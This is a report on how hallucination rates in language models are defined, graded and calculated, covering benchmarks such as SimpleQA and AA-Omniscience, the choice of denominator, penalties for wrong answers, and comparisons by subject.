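# Measuring hallucination rates in language models by subject, and separating confident from hedged fabrications

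## What counts as a hallucination, and how answers are sorted

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their text reads fluently even when it is false. A model may, for example, give the wrong year for a treaty or cite a court case that never took place. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination, a term borrowed from medicine, where it means a sensory experience without an outside stimulus. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of researchers' views in which about 40% preferred "fabrication". In this report, both words mean a specific statement of fact by a model that is false or refers to something that does not exist.

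Researchers measure a model's hallucination rate by asking it a set of questions, sorting the answers, and dividing the number of fabrications by a stated total. Calculating the rate separately for each subject shows whether a model that is reliable on software is also reliable on law. Some researchers also record whether each false answer is stated confidently or hedged, because hedging gives the reader a reason to doubt the answer.

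The sorting comes first, and it needs a decision about what a claim has to be false against.

### The world, or a supplied document

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) distinguishes faithfulness hallucinations, which contradict the text a model was given, from factuality hallucinations, which contradict real-world facts. In its example of the first kind, a news article reports that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the model's summary says the FDA rejected it. Naming Charles Lindbergh as the first man on the moon is an example of the second. An answer can be one kind without being the other. If the article is wrong, a faithful summary repeats its error, and a summary that corrects the error without saying so is unfaithful even though it is true.

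The older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" come from tasks such as summarisation, which always had a source text. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one as one that adds material nobody can verify against it. Open-ended chat often has no source text, so the definitions shifted. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces that shift and reports a stricter position, which reserves "hallucination" for output that doesn't match the evidence the model was supposed to use. Whether a claim is true of the world is then a separate question of factuality, which has to be checked against an outside authority. On that view, many well-known hallucination tests don't measure hallucination. This report uses the broader definition and deals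 mainly with false claims about the world.

### Mistakes and inventions

Within factuality, Cossio separates incorrect facts from fabricated entities. Google's chatbot Bard stated an incorrect fact when it credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first images of a planet outside the solar system. The telescope and the planets are real, but earlier images existed. Fabricated entities include court cases that do not exist and made-up research papers cited in answers about medicine. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes "factual inconsistency" from "factual fabrication", so it uses "fabrication" more narrowly than this report does.

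An invented legal case is harder to check than a real one that has been misdescribed. A lawyer can look up the real case and correct the description, but a search for the invented one finds nothing, and the lawyer has to decide whether the case is imaginary or the search was poor.

Most tests nevertheless count both, largely because of how they grade replies. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test built at OpenAI with 4,326 short questions, each with one stored answer. For the question of who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the stored answer is Michio Sugeno. A reply that names a different real engineer contradicts that answer, and so does a reply that names a person who never lived. The grader is given only the question, the stored answer and the reply, so it can't tell these two errors apart.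 Separating them would mean looking up every wrong name. Both replies also leave the person who asked with a false belief, which is a fair reason to count them together.

### Five replies to one question

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law and health. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. One example question in their grading instructions is which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, an Arkansas Supreme Court decision. The stored answer is Faulkner County.

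The case is real and the answer is right. Mr. and Mrs. Loveless leased the farm to Mr. and Mrs. Diehl, who later sued to enforce an option to buy it. Associate Justice McFaddin (1962), in *Loveless v. Diehl*, places the 79 acres in Faulkner County, and the official report of the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Loveless v. Diehl* gives Faulkner Chancery Court as the court below. (The question dates the decision to 1963, which makes no difference to the county.)

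A model could answer in at least five ways. The third reply below is based on a wrong answer in the grading instructions, and the others are illustrations.

| Reply | Truth and wording | Term | Three-way grade | Adds to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The farm was in Faulkner County." | True, confident | Correct answer | Correct | Yes |
| "I think it was Faulkner County, but I am not certain." | True, hedged | Correct answer | Correct | Yes |
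| "The farm was in Polk County." | False, confident | Confident fabrication | Incorrect | No |
| "I am not certain, but I think it was Polk County." | False, hedged | Hedged fabrication | Incorrect | No |
| "I do not know which county it was in." | No answer given | Abstention | Not attempted | No |

A fabrication is confident if its wording expresses no doubt about the claim. A plain declarative sentence qualifies, even without "definitely" or "certainly". A hedged fabrication explicitly expresses doubt about that claim. The first four replies are attempted answers because each commits to a county. The fifth is an abstention, as is any reply that only asks for more information.

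The commonest score, accuracy, is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. Jackson and colleagues write it as

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

where c counts correct answers, p partially correct ones, i incorrect ones and a abstentions. For the five replies above, c is 2, p is 0, i is 2 and a is 1, so accuracy is 2/5, or 40%. Artificial Analysis keeps this definition in version 1.1 of the test, launched in October 2026: every question counts, whether or not the model chooses to answer it.

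Suppose three models each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 60, the first states falsehoods without hedging, the second offers false guesses with an "I think", and the third says it does not know. All three score 40% on accuracy, even though a lawyer asking these questions would get 60 unhedged falsehoods from the first model and none from the third.

The three-way grade in the table comes from Wei and colleagues, and it counts abstentions separately. It still marks both Polk County replies incorrect, because a reply that contradicts the stored answer is incorrect "even if the contradiction is hedged". Hedging doesn't lower the grade of a correct answer either. A model asked to name Barack Obama's daughters gets full credit if it gives the right names and adds "but I'm not sure". The grading prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) explicitly requires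 the grader to ignore linguistic cues and to count even a random guess as an attempt.

Telling all five kinds of reply apart therefore requires a second judgement, about wording. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) made both judgements. Their raters marked each factual reply as correct, incorrect or abstained, and coded its wording as hedged (such as "I think"), qualified, or assertive (such as "definitely"). The qualified category includes both plain declaratives and statements with words such as "likely", which makes it awkward to sort replies into only two groups. For example, "the farm was in Polk County" and "the farm was likely in Polk County" get the same code, though only the second shows any doubt.

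### Where the sorting gets difficult

The hardest distinction to make is between a hedged guess and an abstention, and tests handle it differently. SimpleQA grades a reply as incorrect if it lists several possible answers without choosing one. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), which cleaned up that test and cut it to 1,000 questions, instead counts such a reply as not attempted.

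One of AA-Omniscience's grading examples asks who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in the theory of knowledge. The stored answer is Carl Ginet. The sample reply says it doesn't know, then adds that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. It is graded "not attempted" because it admits ignorance, even though it offers two names and one is right. Under the same rule, the reply "I do not know, but it could have been Polk County" would probably be graded "not attempted" too. Under SimpleQA's instructions, however, a hedged answer that contradicts the stored one is incorrect. The same reply could therefore count as a fabrication on SimpleQA and an abstention on AA-Omniscience.

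The "Hedged" column in Haas and colleagues' results can also mislead. It gives the share of responses that were not attempted answers, so it mostly counts refusals and doesn't measure how many wrong answers were hedged. For Claude Opus 4, 35.5% of responses were attempted answers, so the column shows 64.5%.

The grade "incorrect" also does not correspond exactly to fabrication. AA-Omniscience has a separate grade for answers that are nearly complete but at the wrong level of detail, yet in one of its examples, "1.5" is graded incorrect because it is incomplete, the stored answer being version "1.5.0" of a software library. Few people would call that a hallucination. Fabrications can also be graded correct. Haas and colleagues instruct their grader to consider only the part of a reply that directly answers the question, so a reply that names Faulkner County and then invents a second lawsuit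 over the same farm would pass as correct. For short questions, the number of incorrect grades is a reasonable proxy for the number of fabrications, with some errors in both directions.

Researchers also disagree about whether the hedged Polk County reply is a hallucination. Kim and colleagues argue that only confident errors are hallucinations, and they group hedged errors with abstentions under "expressed uncertainty". Here, both kinds of false answer count as fabrications but have separate labels, so readers who agree with Kim and colleagues can exclude the hedged ones.

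### What a grade rests on

AA-Omniscience and both versions of SimpleQA are closed-book tests, in which the model answers from memory, without search, tools or supplied documents. Jackson and colleagues tell each model to give just the answer, and that admitting it doesn't know is better than answering wrongly. These instructions encourage the model to abstain and leave little room for it to hedge.

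Results can be very different when a model is allowed to search. Haas and colleagues tested 13 models in 2025, and the best without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 55.3% of the questions correctly. With tools, they report nearly perfect performance. A closed-book score therefore measures recall and poorly predicts how often a product with search will be wrong. Search also brings back the question of faithfulness, since a model can misread the page it finds.

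The reference answer is the stored answer used as the standard. For SimpleQA, one trainer wrote each question and its answer, a second answered it independently, and Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers agreed. They then had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions, and from the disagreements estimated that about 3% of the test was faulty. Some questions were ambiguous, and for others reputable sources contradicted each other. AA-Omniscience uses an automated system, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, to draw its questions from authoritative publications. A reference answer is thus the test makers' best judgement, and if it is wrong, a model can lose a point for a correct answer.

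Reading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so most test makers use a model grader, a second language model that compares each reply with the reference answer. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies themselves and disagreed with the grader on two. Jackson and colleagues tried several models as graders and picked a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash because its grades came closest to those of human readers. Haas and colleagues had a model grade the same replies ten times at a setting that makes its output more random, then read the replies whose grades varied most. Approximate numbers and soft refusals were two recurring causes of the variation. A grader that does well on clear answers may be much less consistent on doubtful ones, and its grades on those determine how many fabrications count as hedged.

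When two people grade the same replies, researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which depends on how often each rater uses each label. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, two raters agreed on the correctness of 92.5% of 120 replies, with a kappa of 0.853. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 49% agreement, and that the raters achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over chance. Kappa for the three wording codes was only 0.498 at first, and rose to 1.0 after the raters reread the definitions and scored the wording again. This is good evidence that they had settled on one rule, but weaker evidence that two other raters would have arrived at it independently.

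High agreement between raters doesn't show that they are applying the right rule. Many replies in the study only asked for missing information, which the rubric classed as abstention. Both raters scored 19 of these replies, and both marked all 19 as incorrect. Sadi and colleagues reviewed 468 replies that contained such requests and reclassified 247 of them, about one in six of all the factual replies in the study, as "abstained".

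## How graded answers become a hallucination rate

The four counts from the accuracy formula (c correct, p partly correct, i incorrect and a abstentions) add up to N, the number of questions. A hallucination rate divides i, the stand-in for fabrications, by one of three totals, and the choice of total can change the result threefold.

| Total | Formula | What the rate estimates | Claude Fable 5.1 |
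|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | i / (c + p + i + a) | How often a question gets a false answer | About 22% |
| Attempted answers | i / (c + p + i) | How often an answer is false, once the model gives one | 22% to 24% |
| Replies that are not correct | i / (p + i + a) | How often a model without the right answer gives a false one | About 69% |

The last formula is the one that Artificial Analysis publishes under the name "hallucination rate".

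The figures in the right-hand column follow from two numbers on the board for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. In autumn 2026 it gave Claude Fable 5.1, a model made by Anthropic, an accuracy of 68%, the highest of any model, and a net score of 46. Both are for the model's maximum effort setting, at which it writes the most text per task. The net score is

net score = 100(c − i) / N

or the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. The share of wrong answers is therefore 68 − 46 = 22%.

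That leaves 10% of the questions for partial answers and abstentions together. If all of these were abstentions, the model attempted 90% of the questions and got 24% of those wrong (22/90). If all were partial answers, it attempted every question and got 22% wrong. Replies that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions, make up 32% of the total, and 69% of them were wrong answers (22/32). Because both published numbers are rounded to whole points, that last rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 73%.

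Fuller figures exist for the test's earlier question set, and they agree well. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 1 September that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of those questions, answered 67.2% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%. Working backwards, it was wrong on 23.8% of all questions and on 25.5% of its attempts. (Some of the answers may come from other models, because Anthropic's service passes requests that trigger a safety filter to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5.)

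Fable 5.1 gave false answers to about two in every nine questions, on a test whose makers had selected the questions for difficulty. Someone who reads that the model "hallucinates 69% of the time" will probably think it answered seven in ten falsely.

### How to lower each rate without knowing more

The hallucination rate over all questions is useful to an organisation that will ask a model thousands of similar questions and wants to know how many false answers to expect. However, a model that refuses every question has a rate of zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a less extreme example, a program that uses a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to anything else. This program never hallucinates, but few people would want to use it because it can answer so little.

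A person deciding whether to believe an answer they already have needs the rate over attempted answers. A model can lower this rate by answering only easy questions. If it answers only the ten easiest questions out of 100, and gets them right, its rate is 0%. The rate also won't hold for a user whose questions are harder than the ones the model attempted.

Artificial Analysis's rate measures how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to give the right one. This is useful to know, since a model that recognises the gaps in its knowledge can run a search or pass the question to a person. But the rate's denominator excludes correct answers, so a model can lower its rate by withholding them. Suppose Fable 5.1 said "I don't know" in place of half of its correct answers. It would still give false answers to 22% of the questions, but the denominator would grow from 32% to 66% of the questions.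 Its hallucination rate would drop from 69% to 33%, even though the model would be less useful and no more truthful.

The same thing happens in reverse when a model learns more. On the earlier question set, the previous model, Claude Fable 5, had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, so it was wrong on 22.0% of all questions. In every 1,000 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 18 more correct answers and 18 more wrong ones, so the two models' net scores were level, but the hallucination rate rose by nine points. About three and a half of those points would have appeared even with the same number of wrong answers, because Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly and the rate is calculated only over the remaining questions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports a similar case in that Opus 5 improved by 7 points on AA-Omniscience over Opus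 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%.

Two models can swap places depending on which total their wrong answers are divided by. In the 2025 results from Jackson and colleagues, the small model Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions, the same share as Fable 5. By Artificial Analysis's rate, Haiku looks much safer, at 26% against 64%. But if partial answers are left out, 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with 25% of Fable 5's.

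The choice of denominator affects comparisons between subjects. A model might give false answers to 10% of the questions in both medicine and law, but answer 80% of the medical questions correctly and only 40% of the legal ones. False answers would then make up 50% (10/20) of the replies that are not correct in medicine, and 17% (10/60) in law. Medicine would look three times worse by this measure, although a user would get false answers equally often in both subjects. A table that gives only one of these rates by subject is hard to interpret, and adding accuracy and the number of abstentions solves most of the problem.

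### Penalties for wrong answers

Accuracy gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right is therefore worth 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero. Guessing never scores worse on average than abstaining, and it usually scores better. Kalai and his co-authors, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that this is a large part of why hallucinations persist. Developers choose training methods and models by their scores on well-known tests, and nine of the ten popular tests Kalai's team examined grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

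*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports SimpleQA results for two OpenAI models. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. The older model was more accurate, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage right gives net scores of about −56 for o4-mini and −5 for GPT-5-mini.

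The usual remedy is to subtract points for errors, as some school examinations do. Let L be the penalty for a wrong answer, and q the chance that the model's answer is right. Abstaining scores zero. Kalai and colleagues' rule sets L at t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers, and the reason takes two lines:

expected score for answering = q − (1 − q)L, which is above zero only if q > L/(1 + L)

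if L = t/(1 − t), then L/(1 + L) = t, so answering pays only if q > t

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. The formula gives 3, which is the number in the 2026 article.) With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the score is ordinary accuracy.

The net score has a penalty of 1, so it rewards any answer that is more likely right than wrong. The right penalty depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. In a pub quiz, 50% confidence is enough to justify an answer. The net score also deducts the full point for a wrong answer even if it was hedged, so it encourages a model to abstain but not to express uncertainty in its answers.

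A model can adjust to the penalty for a wrong answer only if the prompt states it. The AA-Omniscience prompt doesn't indicate how much worse a wrong answer scores than an abstention, so a model could reasonably set its confidence threshold for answering at 20% or 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose including the scoring rule with each question, which they call an open rubric. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a safeguard in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree.

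When no rule was stated, the safeguard lowered accuracy for all four models. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, a drop that would discourage most developers. But its wrong answers also fell, from about 28% of the questions to about 9%, so with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer its score rose from 43 to 52. The other three models also gained under that penalty. Stating the rule helped even without the safeguard. GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 18, and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. Some of the wrong answers on an ordinary test therefore come from models that would have abstained if the penalty for errors had been stated.

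This is good evidence that scoring by accuracy discourages a technique that reduces false answers. It is weaker evidence that such scoring explains why hallucinations have persisted, because the experiment doesn't show that any developer rejected a safeguard for this reason. The paper also concedes that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model that behaves well under an open rubric might still guess in ordinary use.

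One prominent ranking now includes a test with penalised scoring. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience v1.1 as one of the nine tests in its Intelligence Index, the company's overall comparison of models.

### The model that never answers

A model that abstains from every question scores zero under any penalty. In 2025 this would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested, since only three scored above zero. They treat this as a limitation of the net score, though even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. By autumn 2026 the top three models on the newer question set had net scores of 54, 48 and 46, so a model that always abstained would no longer rank near the top.

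Zero is still a useful baseline, because a negative score means that, under that penalty, the user would have been better off with no answers. All four models in the open-rubric experiment scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 when they ran without the safeguard, even though the question stated the penalty. They were overconfident in a fairly strict sense, since fewer than 75% of the answers they chose to give were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

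A score of zero is ambiguous, however, because a model can get it by answering nothing or by answering everything and getting half of it wrong. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could reduce the penalty to half a point. The model that answers everything would then score 25, while the one that answers nothing would stay at zero. The change would also encourage more guessing, because it would lower the threshold for answering from one half to one third.

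It could also change who wins. The leader on the version 1.1 board is Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Together these imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. For a penalty of L, Fable 5.1 scores 68 − 22L and Carbon scores roughly 59 − 5L:

| Penalty | Confidence needed | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
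|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | About 59 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 57 | About 56 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | About 45 |

With a penalty of half a point for a false answer, the two models score almost the same. Fable 5.1 leads at lower penalties and Carbon leads at higher ones, by a margin that soon becomes very large. These are the same answers rescored, and either model might have abstained more if the prompt had stated a penalty of 3. Still, which model ranks higher depends on how much a false answer harms the person asking, which no leaderboard can measure.

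### Answers with many claims

So far each reply has contained one claim, but a biography or a legal memo may contain dozens. For these longer replies, there are two different rates to report. The per-claim rate is the number of false claims divided by the total number of claims. The per-answer rate is the share of answers with at least one false claim. In their theoretical work, Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, but they add that for open-ended requests it would be natural to consider degrees of error, based on the number of falsehoods.

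If each claim is false with probability r, independently of the others, an answer with n claims has

chance of at least one false claim = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If 2% of claims are false, each answer makes 30 claims, and errors are independent, then about 45% of answers (1 − 0.98³⁰) contain at least one false claim. The per-claim rate helps an editor who has to check every sentence plan the work, but the per-answer rate matters more to a lawyer about to file a memo, because one invented case is enough to cause trouble.

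The independence assumption is nearly always wrong. If a model confuses two people with the same name at the start of a biography, the birthplace, degree and employer that follow will probably be wrong too. Errors also cluster in answers about obscure subjects. Suppose the per-claim rate is zero for the half of the answers about famous people and 4% for the other half. The average is still 2%, but only about 35% of the answers contain a false claim.

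In a set of 100 answers with 30 claims each, 60 of the 3,000 claims might be false. If those 60 claims make up the whole of two answers, the per-answer rate is 2%. If they are spread over 60 answers, one in each, the rate is 60%. A model that writes a sound summary and then adds one invented reference at the end could plausibly produce the second pattern. A per-claim rate of 2% is therefore compatible with any per-answer rate from 2% to 60%, and the 45% from the formula is only a rough guide. Researchers who want the per-answer rate need to count it directly.

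Answer length affects both the per-claim and per-answer hallucination rates. The per-answer rate tends to rise with each added claim, because any claim could be wrong. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the per-answer rate is 18% for 10 claims, 45% for 30 and 87% for 100. A model can therefore lower its per-answer rate just by writing less.

Asking a model for more detail can move the per-claim rate in either direction. The model may run out of well-known facts and turn to ones it recalls less reliably, which raises the rate. It may also pad the answer with safe statements, which lowers it. An answer with 3 false claims out of 30 has a rate of 10%, and adding 30 obvious truths cuts the rate to 5% without removing any of the false claims. Comparing two models on long answers therefore requires knowing how many claims each one made, and preferably keeping the answers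 roughly equal in length.

The hallucination rate also depends on the averaging method. Suppose a model writes a short answer with 1 false claim in 10 and a long one with 1 in 90. Pooling all the claims gives 2 in 100, or 2%. Averaging the two answers' rates gives about 5.6%, because the short answer counts as much as the long one. Either method is defensible, but if legal answers contain 90 claims and medical ones 10, a pooled overall rate will mostly reflect the legal answers.

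## Short factual questions sorted by subject

Short factual questions are the simplest way to compare subjects, because each reply contains only one claim. Many tests still don't allow this comparison. Jackson and colleagues point out that some cover a single field, while others, such as SimpleQA, mix fields but report only an overall score. They created AA-Omniscience to try to fill this gap.

### Writing 6,000 questions

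The six subjects are business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and a combined group of science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose them because they account for 44% of American wages, people in these fields increasingly use language models, and the work depends on exact facts. The 42 topics divide into 89 sub-topics, such as taxation and Python data libraries. The questions are for specialists. One is how many arteries cross the pelvic brim to enter the lesser pelvis in adult men, which few patients would ask a chatbot.

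An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative publications, then revised or discarded them. Every question needed one correct answer, short enough to be a name, date, number or place. It also had to be about the subject itself and not about a particular document. The agent's revisions show how this worked:

| First draft | Problem | Outcome |
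|---|---|---|
| Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law? | Several cases fit | Narrowed to a Privy Council case decided in 2020 |
| What error does "the example of super.prop" throw? | Refers to an example in one document | Rewritten to ask which JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on super.prop |
| How much would the Bingham Canyon mine produce at a copper price of 70 cents per pound? | Ambiguous | Removed |
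| When did someone last modify the Python 3.13 documentation? | Only about the document | Removed |

Law is a partial exception to the rule about documents. A legal question may refer to a particular section of a statute, because knowing the law includes knowing what statutes say.

The questions also had to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answer. To check this, Jackson and colleagues ran them on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. Because models tend to get these questions wrong, a rate from AA-Omniscience will be much higher than the rate on everyday questions in the same field.

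The prompt names the subject and topic before each question. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a paper on how well models assess themselves, reprints a completed example. Its label is humanities and social sciences, "and in particular Philosophy", and the question is in what year Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". The label gives the model some context that a real user might leave out. The rest of the prompt is an instruction to answer briefly and to admit not knowing.

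Each model answers each question once. To check whether one run was enough, Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times with a sample of models. The standard deviation of the overall net score was below 0.005, presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, so 0.005 would be half a point on the published scale. Scores for a single subject will vary more because they are based on fewer questions.

### The leaders in November 2025

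At launch, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in three of the six subjects: law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Weaker models' rankings also varied by subject. Grok 4 Fast, for example, ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

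Jackson and colleagues concluded that people should choose a model for their own field rather than by its overall rank. That is sensible advice, but the top model in a subject could still fabricate many answers. Across all six subjects, Grok 4 answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave false answers to 64% of the rest, or about 39% of all questions. Claude 4.1 Opus was right on 36% and wrong on about 31%. A hospital that picked Grok 4 because it led in health would know only that the other 35 models had lower net scores there, not how often Grok 4 was wrong.

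The leaders were also close together, with less than five points between first and third place overall. By March 2026, Jackson and colleagues had reported 41% accuracy and a net score of nearly 4 for Grok 4 on the same version of the test, whereas the launch figures imply a net score of about zero. Between the two sets of figures, Artificial Analysis replaced the model that grades the answers because the old one was no longer available. The new grader is a likely cause of the difference, though a fresh run or corrections to the questions could also have contributed. If a model's score can move by about three points when the model hasn't changed, some of the closer subject results could probably have been reversed.

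### What changed in version 1.1

All three subject leaders were soon out of date. The overall results moved quickly over the following year:

| Date | Version | Highest net score | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% |
| March 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 56% |
| August 2026 | 1 | Claude Fable 5, 43 | Claude Fable 5, 65% |
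| Autumn 2026 | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% |

In the March results, one model improved on its predecessor without recalling more. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 56% of questions correctly, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answered 55%. But the figures from Jackson and colleagues imply that wrong answers fell from 40% of all questions to 22%, which raised the net score from 16 to 33.

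The rise from 43 in August to 54 in the autumn, however, coincided with a change in the questions. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000, dropping at least half of the originals. It removed "saturated" questions, which had become too easy to separate the models, and the 600 questions it had published from the first version, which developers could have used in training. It also corrected questions that were ambiguous or had errors, and added new ones.

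Removing easy questions lowers an unchanged model's score. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and 250 wrongly, and abstains on 150. Its net score is 35. If the test makers remove 300 saturated questions, all of which the model answered correctly, it has 300 right and 250 wrong out of 700, and its net score falls to 7. The share of all questions that it answers wrongly rises from 25% to 36%. The hallucination rate over replies that are not correct stays at 62.5% (250/400). In practice this rate can change too, since version 1.1 has new and corrected questions.

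Artificial Analysis reports that most models score lower on version 1.1 and attributes this to the change in questions. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher, with 46 on the new questions and about 43 on the old ones (level with Claude Fable 5). The old score is calculated from the company's September figures of 67.2% right and about 23.8% wrong. No fixed number of points converts an old score into a new one, so models can be compared fairly only on the same version. The same problem applies within subjects. If many of the saturated questions were about software and few were about law, software scores would fall more than law scores, and models would seem to have become worse at software.

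The new version has its own public questions. Across 86 models at launch, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between net scores on the public and private questions, and an average difference of 0.2 points. If models later do noticeably better on the public questions than on the private ones, their developers have probably trained on the public questions.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the version 1.1 board. Of its replies that were not correct, 4% were false answers, so it gave false answers to fewer than one question in twenty. Argon isn't among the top three by net score, so its net score is at most 46, which means it answered no more than about half of the questions correctly. It abstained or gave a partial answer on roughly half of them or more. That might suit someone who can look up the remaining answers elsewhere.

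### What the subject chart ranks

Artificial Analysis publishes a chart of scores by subject, with a row of colours for each model. The scores are normalised within each subject. In both law and health, for example, the highest score is green and the lowest is red, whatever the scores themselves are. A model's row therefore doesn't show that it hallucinates more in the red subjects than in the green ones.

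A common way to normalise scores like this is

normalised score = (model's score − lowest score in the subject) / (highest score in the subject − lowest score in the subject)

which gives the best model 1 and the worst 0. Here is how it would work for three invented models:

| Model | Net score in law | Colour in law | Net score in health | Colour in health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | Green | 40 | Red |
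| B | 10 | Middle | 50 | Middle |
| C | −10 | Red | 60 | Green |

Model A's net score is ten points higher in health than in law, although the colours make it look good at law and bad at health. It is red in health only because the other two models score even higher there. Every model in this example does better in health than in law, which the colours do not show.

The colours also don't show how far apart the models are. The best and worst models differ by 20 points in health and 40 in law, but both columns run from red to green. Each model's colour depends on the other models in the comparison, too. Adding a fourth model with a health score of −20 would move A from red to a fairly green 0.75 without changing any of A's answers.

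Each colour also stands for a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A model that is right on 50% of the legal questions and wrong on 40% gets the same colour as one that is right on 10% and never wrong. So even within one subject, the chart can't show which model fabricates least. Artificial Analysis uses the same method for programming languages within software engineering, so the same cautions apply there.

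### Why the raw rates would still need care

Comparing fabrication rates across subjects requires the number of false answers and the number of questions asked in each subject. Anyone can collect these for a model by running it on the public questions. But Jackson and colleagues warn against using the 600 public questions from the first version for this, because the set is too small to give reliable results for a subject or a topic. An even split would give about 100 questions per subject.

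Selecting questions for difficulty would distort comparisons between subjects even if each subject had plenty of questions. A model might get 2% of ordinary health questions wrong and 20% of ordinary legal questions. If the test makers keep only the questions that about half of their trial models miss, the model's measured error rates could be similar in both subjects, because the filter removes most of the easy health questions. A filter that is stricter in one subject can also make similar rates look different. AA-Omniscience is well suited to comparing two models on the same hard legal questions, but much less suited to measuring how risky law is compared with medicine.

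The grading instructions from Jackson and colleagues allow some rounding in ordinary numbers but require section numbers and software versions to match exactly. Such answers are probably more common in law and software than in the humanities, so a near miss is more likely to count as false in those subjects.

### Other ways of dividing by subject

*HalluScore* (2026), another question-answering test sorted by subject, removed its law category because law differs so much between countries, particularly in the Arab region, where national legislation and interpretations of Islamic law vary. In AA-Omniscience, the question can name the court or jurisdiction, as in the Arkansas farm case. This makes legal questions answerable, but the result then depends on which countries' law the test covers.

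*HalluScore* also merged psychology into health, so its health category includes beliefs about mental health and cognitive biases. A "health" rate from that test would describe something quite different from one based on counting arteries. *HalluScore* also selected for difficulty, and many of the questions it excluded were straightforward. The paper found hallucinations more likely when a question involved similar names, numerical facts or precise specialist knowledge. Some of the apparent differences between subjects may therefore come from how many such questions each one contains.

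Raw rates by subject do exist for a related task. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audits references that several models supplied for academic writing in four fields, and reports these hallucination rates:

| Field | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Language processing and AI | 26.6% |
| Biomedical research | 39.4% |
| Climate and environmental science | 41.8% |
| Structural engineering | 50.1% |

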